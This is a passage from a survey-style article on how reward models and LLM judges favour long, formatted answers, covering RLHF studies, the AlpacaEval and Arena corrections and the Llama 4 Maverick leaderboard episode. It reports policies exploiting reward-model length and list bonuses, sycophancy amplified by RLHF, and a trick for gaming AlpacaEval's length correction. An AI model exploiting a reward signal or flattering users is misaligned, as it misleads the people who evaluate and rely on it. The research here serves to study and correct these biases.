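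Mozo Quesada and colleagues adapted the method to names. The model writes a story with placeholders for its characters, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, and a program draws one set. This reduced name repetition by 89% on average. Placeholders alone did not solve the problem, so the second step matters, but the study didn't try five sets without probabilities. The strictest version also counts the names already used and rejects the frequent ones. It brought the reduction to 95% but used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. Three readers compared this version's stories with ordinary ones without knowing which was which. They preferred its names in 6 of the 8 comparisons that weren't ties and found the ordinary stories more creative in 7 of 10, but with so few comparisons either result could be chance.

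## Length and formatting, from preference data to trained models

Length is easy to count, so researchers can track it through training, from the preference labels to the reward model to the policy. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this with 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack pairs answers from technical forums and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

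For each collection, they trained a reward model and then used it to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

### How much of the reward came from length

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide. The rise in average reward within a bin is a gain at fixed length. The rest of the gain comes from moving into bins of longer answers, which scored higher even before training. Suppose training raises the score of 100-token answers from 0 to 0.1 and of 200-token answers from 1 to 1.1. If the model's answers also grow from 100 to 200 tokens, its score rises by 1.1, of which only 0.1 is a gain at fixed length.

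Gains at fixed length made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from the trained policy were as short as the original ones, so few length bins contained both. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths stayed closer together and the fixed-length share rose to 15%. Stack's answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow. The method also counts any gain from useful content in the extra words as a gain from length.

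Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length. It gives the highest reward to answers of a chosen target length L:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|.

A panel of prompted OpenAI models compared each policy's answers with the original model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won and, in brackets, the average length of its answers in tokens.

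| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward | 58 (230) | 58 (257) | 63 (94) |
| Trained on length alone | 56 (118) | 59 (252) | 64 (98) |
| Trained on length alone, no KL penalty | 53 (167) | 58 (248) | 51 (163) |
| Original model, longest of eight answers | 48 (141) | 57 (249) | 52 (117) |

A reward that ignores content did about as well as one learned from tens of thousands of preferences. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method and still won more often, which doesn't fit the explanation that the judges simply liked long answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out repetitive filler, so the policy has to reach the target length by describing things more fully. If so, the training did improve the answers, but the learned reward models contributed little beyond rewarding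 length.

### How a slight skew grows

The preference data were only mildly skewed toward longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would match the label in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

A correlation measures how closely scores follow length, not how much each extra word raises them. On WebGPT, the reward model predicted the label only 61.5% of the time, about six points better than always choosing the longer answer. It had evidently learned little besides length, so even a small bonus for length could account for most of the variation in its scores. A bonus of 0.23 is enough to reproduce a 55.7% preference for the longer answer.

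Singhal and colleagues also tracked the score gap for each training pair over several rounds of training. Most gaps stayed near zero, and the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. A constant preference for length would produce this pattern if the evaluator could find no other difference between the answers. The preference depends on the training data. A reward model trained to prefer harmless answers gave scores that had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because refusals are short, and the policy trained with it didn't produce longer answers.

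Newer data have not removed the length bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation with length of 0.53 for a standard reward model trained on a newer collection that has no explicit preference for length.

Policy training can then amplify a skew much further. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant on data in which about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. In a summarization task, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but the trained policy's summaries doubled in length. Training for factual consistency instead made summaries shorter and caused them to omit numbers. Averaging five separately pretrained reward models didn't prevent any of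 this, because all five made the same mistakes.

In the exact solution for KL-regularized training, a reward bonus b for lists multiplies their odds by exp(b/β) if they are otherwise like other answers. Raising the share of lists from 8% to 50% multiplies their odds by 11.5, which requires b to be about 2.4 times β. At β = 0.1, that is a bonus of 0.24, and an evaluator with that bonus would pick the list in only 56% of otherwise equal pairs.

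The bonus for lists is harder to explain, since lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a similar problem, the tendency of trained models to agree with whatever the user believes. It shows that whether training makes this behaviour more or less common depends on the covariance between the behaviour and the learned reward among the base policy's answers. To a first approximation, the behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average. By the same reasoning, lists would become more common if answers with lists scored higher for any reason, including their length or completeness.

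### A few hundred formatted pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced a formatting bias into reward models. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, and removed every pair that contained the format they were studying. Then they added a small number of pairs in which both answers had the same content and the formatted one was labeled as preferred. They tested each resulting reward model on 200 other answers, with and without the format. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the formatted version scored higher, with ties counted as half.

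| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

Zhang and colleagues added at most about 500 pairs. So few were effective because the responses in each added pair differed only in format, so only format could explain the label, and because the researchers had removed all the pairs that might have contradicted it. The percentages count how often a version won, however narrowly, so 88% means a consistent preference for bold text but not necessarily a large one. Ordinary data can produce even more consistent preferences without any tampering. When the researchers left the formatted pairs in, the reward model preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5%.

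They then trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al.) on preference pairs labelled by the reward models. Bold text and lists became more common with every reward model, even the one whose training data had contained neither. The increase was larger when they repeated the process in rounds, with fresh answers from the partly trained policy each time. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the policy was about as biased as one trained in a single pass on 60,000, and later rounds increased the bias. PPO, which also scores fresh answers throughout training, had a similar effect. A policy can only exploit a bonus for lists if some of its answers contain lists, and each round produces more answers that do.

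The labelling criteria may matter too. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately, and the preferred answers were 13% longer than the rejected ones. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 gave one overall preference, and the preferred answers were 36% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that specific criteria draw attention away from format. However, the two collections contain different kinds of answers, so the gap doesn't clearly support the claim that length gets more weight when the task is less specified. AlpacaEval compares other models with GPT-4, whose answers were long and usually better, so much of the 36% could reflect quality.

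### When longer answers deserve to win

Hu and colleagues divide quality into desirability and information mass, which helps in judging such differences, but their measure of information, a form of entropy, is crude. By this measure, answers full of broad, unrelated detail had about as much information as ordinary answers, but they won far fewer comparisons. The measure therefore counts irrelevant information, so desirability has to cover relevance as well as correctness. The division can explain why a padded answer lost, but it doesn't predict how much detail a question needs.

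Hu and colleagues found that people preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to its ordinary ones 62% of the time, and its concise answers to the ordinary ones only 11% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 66% and 16%. GPT-4 chose both the detailed and the concise answers more often than people did, so it showed no clear excess preference for length on these answers. All ten reward models they tested also scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest. They call this length bias, although people would rank the three kinds of answer in the same order.

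The right amount of detail depends on the question. When the question was only whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. GPT-4's average preference for detail was close to people's, but it also favored detail on this question, which needed very little.

Length doesn't explain all the improvement from preference training either. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of the Tulu 2 model before and after DPO, which made their answers about 40% longer. Against GPT-4's usual answers, DPO raised the models' win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Against GPT-4 answers of similar length to the models' own, the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points, so between two thirds and five sixths of the improvement remained. That is far more than the 2% on WebGPT, but the Tulu 2 figure measures a judge's verdicts,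 while the WebGPT figure measures a reward model's own scores.

### Balancing the data or discarding a length score

The simplest way to stop a reward model from learning a length preference is to balance its training data. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in length. In each group, they discarded pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one.

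Balancing the preference data by length brought the correlation between score and length close to zero on WebGPT and Stack. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, barely above chance, and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. On RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%, while the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because people's choices in the unseen pairs still favour longer answers, so a model that stops using length loses a useful predictor. The policy trained on the balanced Stack data suggests that the loss can be worth it. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the original model's, and the panel of judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO policy's 57% of the time. For the balanced RLCD policy, that figure was only 44%.

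Singhal and colleagues had more success with the reward models when they added pairs in which the rejected answer came from a different question, although this change doesn't target length. Correlations with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. These pairs may make the reward model rely less on length by forcing it to use the question, which ordinary Bradley–Terry training doesn't always do. The policies still wrote longer answers than the original model.

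*ODIN* (2024) keeps the data and changes the reward model. The model has two output layers, or heads, which produce a quality score q and a length score l. Their sum takes the place of the single score in the Bradley–Terry loss. A second term in the loss pushes the two scores apart:

|correlation of q with length| − correlation of l with length.

This term is lowest when l follows length exactly and q is uncorrelated with length. A third term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different features. The length head learns whatever length can explain about the labels, and the developers discard that head before training the policy.

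ODIN nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length on a collection of human-written and human-rated conversations, and lowered accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In a study with eight students, raters preferred answers from ODIN-trained policies to answers of similar average length from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

A reward model can still prefer longer answers when its scores have almost no correlation with length. The preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of the test pairs. ODIN was right on 82.4% of those pairs but on only 45.4% of the rest, so it must have chosen the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The training term measures correlation across a batch of answers to many prompts, so it can reach zero even if the model tends to prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

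Zhang and colleagues applied the two-headed design to formatting by counting bold words and list items instead of tokens. Few answers contain bold text, so many batches have none, and the researchers skipped the correlation term for those. The preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53% and the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5%, while accuracy on RewardBench stayed roughly the same. Deleting all pairs with either format removed the bias just as well, but it removed 57% of the data, and accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points in every category.

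### Questions that call for a longer answer

Both remedies treat length the same way for every prompt. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that people's preference for length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a fuller answer than someone who asks what gives garlic its spice. The table shows how the remedies compared when Bu, Huo and colleagues tested them on WebGPT. The last column is calculated from their failure rates, assuming that people chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, as Singhal and colleagues found in the same dataset.

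| Reward model | Accuracy | Failures when people chose the longer answer | Failures when people chose the shorter answer | Share of pairs in which the model chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 73% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | 48% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | 59% |

Both uniform remedies more than doubled the failures on pairs that Bu and colleagues call "length-sensitive". They count a pair as length-sensitive whenever people chose the longer answer, whatever the prompt was. An evaluator that always chose the longer answer would never fail on those pairs, so any reduction in length bias is likely to raise the failure rate there. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence that the remedies overcorrected. So is the last column, which shows that people chose the longer answer in more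 than half of the pairs and the corrected models chose it in slightly less than half.

The adaptive model adds a third head, which reads only the prompt and sets how much the length score counts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · l(x, y).

In the egg example, this would let the surface difference vary with the question. The model chose the longer answer about as often as people did and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary reward model. With two other base models, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one but more accurate than either uniform remedy.

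Accuracy on WebGPT doesn't show whether p(x) is larger for the right questions. Bu and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers from four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, by lengthening one answer in each pair and shortening the other. From forum to forum, the adaptive model's reliance on length rose and fell with people's more closely than ODIN's or the ordinary model's did. The study covers only four forums and doesn't compare vague questions with specific ones. A model of this kind could learn a larger p(x) for vague questions, and this growing weight on length would be reasonable if people who ask them do prefer fuller answers.

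The policies followed the same pattern. Answers averaged 261 tokens with the ordinary reward model, 228 with the adaptive one, 206 with ODIN and 125 with balanced data. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy in 37% of its comparisons with the ordinary one, and the ordinary policy in 28%. A preference for longer answers can't explain that result, because the adaptive policy's answers were shorter. It could help explain why the balanced-data policy, with by far the shortest answers, lost 45% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and won only 25%.

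*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some newer reward models trained on curated data overcorrect for length, preferring concise wrong answers to correct ones. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee try to avoid bias toward either long or short answers by training on counterfactual pairs that separate an answer's content from its verbosity.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, object that targeted fixes such as balanced data, length penalties and separate heads tend to be ad hoc and may lack guarantees. They prove that, under certain conditions, one can recover the features that reflect real preferences without knowing in advance which bias to look for. One condition is that the annotators have no bias in common. If every annotator favoured longer answers for no good reason, the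 method could not distinguish that habit from a real standard of quality.

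## Correcting leaderboards for length and style

People who run chatbot leaderboards also have to deal with preferences that their graders share. They can't retrain the graders, so they adjust the results afterwards. Two well-known rankings, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, do this with a regression. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. AlpacaEval instead has GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, compare answers to 805 fixed instructions. Neither ranking defines in much detail what makes an answer better.

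### AlpacaEval at equal length

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo both as the judge and as the baseline that each model is compared with. For every instruction, the judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The original developers randomized the order of the answers but didn't correct for length, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data the developers analysed. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

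Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model m beats baseline b on instruction x) = σ((θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

The θ values are the general strengths of the two models. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function keeps the length term between −1 and 1 before weighting, so each further increase in length counts for less. The coefficient φ is the weight on length, which the researchers estimate separately for each model. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ values allow for models that do relatively better or worse on hard instructions.

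The researchers estimate the γ values once, from all the models together, and then fit the remaining parameters one model at a time, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change existing scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set ΔL to zero, compute the probability for each instruction and take the average. The corrected figure is a prediction, because the judge never sees answers of equal length.

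Suppose a model's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, φ is 0.8, and the other two terms add up to −0.4. The length term is 0.8 · tanh(−1), or about −0.61, so the predicted win rate is σ(−1.01), or 27%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.4), or 40%. If the answer were padded until it was one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the ordinary win rate would rise to 55%, but the length-controlled win rate would stay at 40%.

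Real models come fairly close to this. Dubois and colleagues told several models to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible. The table gives their win rates in percent.

| Model | Ordinary: detailed | Ordinary: default | Ordinary: concise | Controlled: detailed | Controlled: default | Controlled: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
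| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail raised its score by 14.3 points before the correction and 1.6 after it. Claude 2.1 gained 8.7 points before and 5.0 after. On the log-odds scale, the correction removed about 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's gain and a little over half of Claude's. The remaining gain isn't necessarily bias, because a more thorough answer may well include something useful.

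The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to the Arena's human ranking. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is suggestive rather than conclusive (p = 0.07), because there were few models and little room for improvement. The Arena's ranking was not corrected for length at the time, so it still reflected voters' taste for long answers. Removing the effect of length from GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts improved the match anyway, which suggests that the judge gave length more weight than people did.

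The correction moved some models a long way in the rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. Snorkel's version of Mistral, which used best-of-16 selection and wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight. The largest losses were among open models that had been through preference training. Dubois and colleagues think these models may have exploited AlpacaEval's length bias.

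The correction can be exploited. Someone could cut a model's answers down to a few characters, except where they are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers would then lose and the normal-length ones would win, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. With GPT-4's answers, this trick turned an ordinary win rate of 3.7% into a controlled one of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on φ, the weight on length, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length, and the figure fell to 12.2%. Even the unpenalized 25.9% is below the 30% to 38% that GPT-4 versions earned with their answers intact, so the trick wouldn't have helped here. But it shows that the prediction can be badly wrong when a model has few losing answers of normal length.

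### Style control on the Arena

The Arena computes its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, by running a logistic regression of the votes on which two models took part. In August 2024 its operators, a research group called LMSYS, added four measures of style to this regression. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, these are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression becomes

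P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄),

where the β values are the models' strengths, each z compares the two answers on one measure, and each γ is the weight of that measure. Every z starts as (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count). A 520-token answer against a 500-token one therefore gets 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gets 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then normalized the measures so that their coefficients could be compared.

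| Measures included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

To see what 0.249 means, suppose model A's answers are usually one unit longer than model B's on the normalized scale, and A wins 60% of their contests. The log-odds of 60% are 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 leaves 0.156, so A's adjusted win rate is 54%. On the Arena's rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the adjustment cuts A's lead over B by 43 points.

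The formatting coefficients depend heavily on which other variables are in the regression. The coefficient for lists is 0.111 when the regression omits length and 0.031 when it includes length, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. Most of the apparent preference for lists could equally be described as a preference for length.

LMSYS reported these changes in the overall ranking, among others:

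| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models, had been level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was reputed to be much stronger, but they fell well behind it after the correction for length and style. On a subset of harder prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to a tie for first place and GPT-4o mini down from fourth to eleventh.

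Length has by far the largest coefficient, yet Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length. A model's rating shifts by the coefficient times how much the model differs from its opponents on that feature, so a model that uses unusually little formatting can gain a lot even if the coefficient is small. Controlling for formatting alone also captures part of the effect of length.

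In April 2025 the Arena's operators added emoji count and tone to their regression, and used a Gemini model to classify each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In the regression, according to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral one −0.026, both small next to the 0.238 for length. Emoji count had almost no association with winning after controlling for the other features (−0.004).

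### Llama 4 Maverick

That same month, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed how much a tuned version of a model could gain on the Arena. Meta's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta released a different version for download.

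Users soon noticed that the public version of Llama 4 lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the experimental version on the leaderboard. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it gave longer and more engaging answers than the public version. The Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

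Meta replied that the Arena entry was a chat-optimized version, one of many it experiments with. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules didn't forbid custom versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental, but hadn't said that its results didn't apply to the downloadable model. The Arena then ranked the released version, which placed below the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*. A few weeks later, in remarks that Willison also quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, likewise said that the released version ranked lower because it hadn't been tuned for the Arena.

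Style may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions were trained differently and may also have differed in accuracy or helpfulness. The experimental version did drop when the operators controlled for style and tone, so at least part of its rank was associated with those features. The tiny emoji coefficient suggests that the emoji themselves weren't the reason it won votes, but the coefficient is an average over all models, so it is weak evidence about one that used emoji so freely.

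A regression on style also can't correct for the choice of which version to submit. A study quoted in Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena before the Llama 4 release. If 27 equally good variants each had a random rating error of about 10 points, the top-rated one would score about 20 points too high by chance. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejects the charge of favouritism and says any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. The rule on customized versions is now stricter. Under a policy updated in April, developers must confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to publish, and Arena removes the score if the two differ (Arena, 2026).

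### Does the correction remove quality too?

The coefficients on length and formatting measure associations in the votes. LMSYS acknowledged this from the start and gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Suppose answers differ in length only because some include a check of the working. The check makes an answer one unit longer and, by catching errors, raises its log-odds of winning by 0.5. The regression would then estimate a length coefficient of 0.5 and deduct the entire benefit of the check, even though no voter cared about length.

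Lamparth and colleagues make the same objection to reward-model corrections that subtract a feature's linear contribution. Length can affect a score through several mechanisms at once, some legitimate and some not, and preference data alone isn't enough to tell them apart. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proved a similar limit for judges' verdicts. Lamparth and colleagues add that the coefficient used in such a correction depends on the particular set of answers as much as on the evaluator, so it may not hold once developers start optimizing for the corrected score. The Arena's length coefficient was nearly the same in April 2025 as in August 2024, which is mildly reassuring, but a stable association can still be confounded.

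The correction doesn't necessarily punish good models for writing long answers, because being strong and wordy on average isn't enough to produce a length coefficient. The regression already has a term for each model's strength, so if a model's answers were always longer than its opponents' by the same amount, the regression couldn't separate length from strength. The length coefficient depends mostly on variation between prompts, specifically whether A does better against B than usual when A's answer is longer than usual. However, a model may still write more on exactly those prompts where it has more to say, and the regression can't fully separate the two effects in that case.

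The verbosity test is better evidence for the correction than the regression, because the researchers deliberately changed the length of the answers. If the controlled score had removed a lot of real quality, telling a model to be detailed might be expected to lower that score. Among the models in the table, only Mixtral's fell, by half a point. This is still only a rough check, because the instruction changes content as well as length. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials, which could vary length and formatting independently of which model wrote the answer.

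Dubois and colleagues' score estimates how two models would compare if their responses were equally long. They list as a limitation the assumption that readers want this comparison. It may suit someone choosing a model for short replies on a phone, but someone who values thorough explanations may prefer the uncorrected ranking.

Both regressions give length the same weight for every prompt, so neither can show whether that weight grows when the task is vague. Researchers could test this on the Arena's data by letting the length coefficient vary with how much a prompt leaves open. A larger coefficient on vague prompts would fit the claim that length counts for more when a task is underspecified, at least for people, though the increase could be justified, as with the adaptive reward model. AlpacaEval's data would allow the same test for an LLM judge, but it has only 805 instructions.

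The Arena's votes can also be used to test how reward models handle conflicts between style and preference. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test set of such conflicts from the votes. Four of five reward models scored 37% or lower, some well below that, while guessing would give 50%.

### The Arena's practice in late 2026

Style control appears to be the default on the Arena's main text ranking, although the evidence is indirect. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the operators made ordinary Bradley–Terry, without style control, the default for ranking search-assisted models, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. They probably would not have announced this if the other rankings were also uncorrected. In 2026, andreferretti, a user of the data-sharing site Hugging Face, reported in *Text style control is out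 of sync* that a model in the website's top ten was missing from the style-controlled dataset, and an Arena developer updated the dataset to match the website. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction. The data company Scale AI also uses style control on its competing leaderboard, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

The operators have since used the same method for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026 they began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had converted into contests partway through. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had just been talking to. The operators added a term to the regression for each bias. Correcting for position is much easier to justify than correcting for length, because nobody thinks an answer is better for being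 on the left. Correcting for developer is harder to justify, since a model from the same company may continue the conversation more smoothly.

Whether to apply the correction matters more now that the leading models' scores are so close. In the Arena (2026) text ranking updated on 22 November, after 9.2 million votes on 427 models, first and tenth place were 26 points apart, which is less than the 43-point length advantage in the example above.

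## Finding biases with controlled rewrites and automated search

The Arena's length coefficient could reflect voters' taste for long answers or the extra content that long answers tend to have. Researchers can separate the two by changing an answer's length and leaving everything else alone. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, and any gap between their scores should come from the feature that changed, but in practice a language model does the rewriting and rarely changes only what it was told to.

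### Why one rewrite isn't enough

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing the average scores of answers with and without a feature fails to measure a reward model's preference for that feature. If the negative film reviews in a collection also have more typos, the difference in averages includes the penalty for typos, and a model whose scores don't depend on sentiment will seem to penalize negative reviews.

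Having GPT-4o rewrite each review with the opposite sentiment solves that problem but creates another, because GPT-4o nearly always fixes typos, whatever change it was asked for. A messy original would then compete with a tidy rewrite. The remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. For an answer y that lacks the feature, the measured effect is

r(x, add(y)) − r(x, remove(add(y))),

where "add" and "remove" are GPT-4o's rewrites. Both texts have now been through GPT-4o, so the tidying cancels out. For an answer that already has the feature, the rewrites run in the opposite order.

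Reber and colleagues tested this by measuring the effect of starting a review with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One such review began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. Its first rewrite began with "Great" and its second with "It was great", and both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole collection, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimates from the other two methods moved further from zero.

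The cancellation assumes that unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the score equally with and without the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because making an answer longer usually adds information and making it shorter removes some. Even so, double rewriting gave much smaller length effects than simple averages did on several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method, which is a reason for caution about raw correlations between score and length.

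### Five features, changed one at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to test four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They studied length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 queries, rewrote the answers to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote them again to remove it. For a query about the health benefits of exercise, the plain answer says that exercise helps keep blood pressure and weight healthy, while the jargon version credits it with "hemodynamic homeostasis" and the breakdown of fat in adipocytes.

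Three people compared the two versions in each pair. Let m be 1 if the model prefers the altered answer and 0 if not, and let h be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) · Σ m

miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ |m − h|.

Skew is how often the model picks the altered answer, and ideally it equals how often people pick that answer. Miscalibration is how often the model disagrees with the human majority. Miscalibration can be 100% even when skew is ideal, for example if people prefer the altered answer in half the pairs and the model prefers it only in the other half.

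The models preferred the altered answer in more than 60% of cases, and the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4%, but the results varied by feature. Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but so did people, so the largest skew in the study isn't a bias when measured against human preferences. Reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models chose vague answers about 61% of the time, again far more often than people did. On both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in over half the pairs, which is worse than chance.

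The LLM judges had somewhat different weaknesses from the reward models. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

The human votes are an unreliable standard for some of these features. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by scoring a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, leaving out ties. Three people flipping coins would average 75% on this measure. The raters averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, so a conflict with the majority on any single pair means little for those two features. People's overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable because it averages many votes. Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers themselves were the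 raters for that feature.

Some pairs also differ in more than the intended feature. The longer answer about exercise adds information, suggesting jogging or cycling for half an hour a day. In one printed example of vagueness, the vague answer is divided into labelled items while the specific one is in paragraphs, so a preference for structure could explain part of the apparent preference for vagueness.

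### From training labels to preferences

To look for the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated the difference in each feature with which answer won. On the rewritten pairs, the features tended to help an answer with a reward model (average correlation +0.36) and slightly hurt it with people (−0.12).

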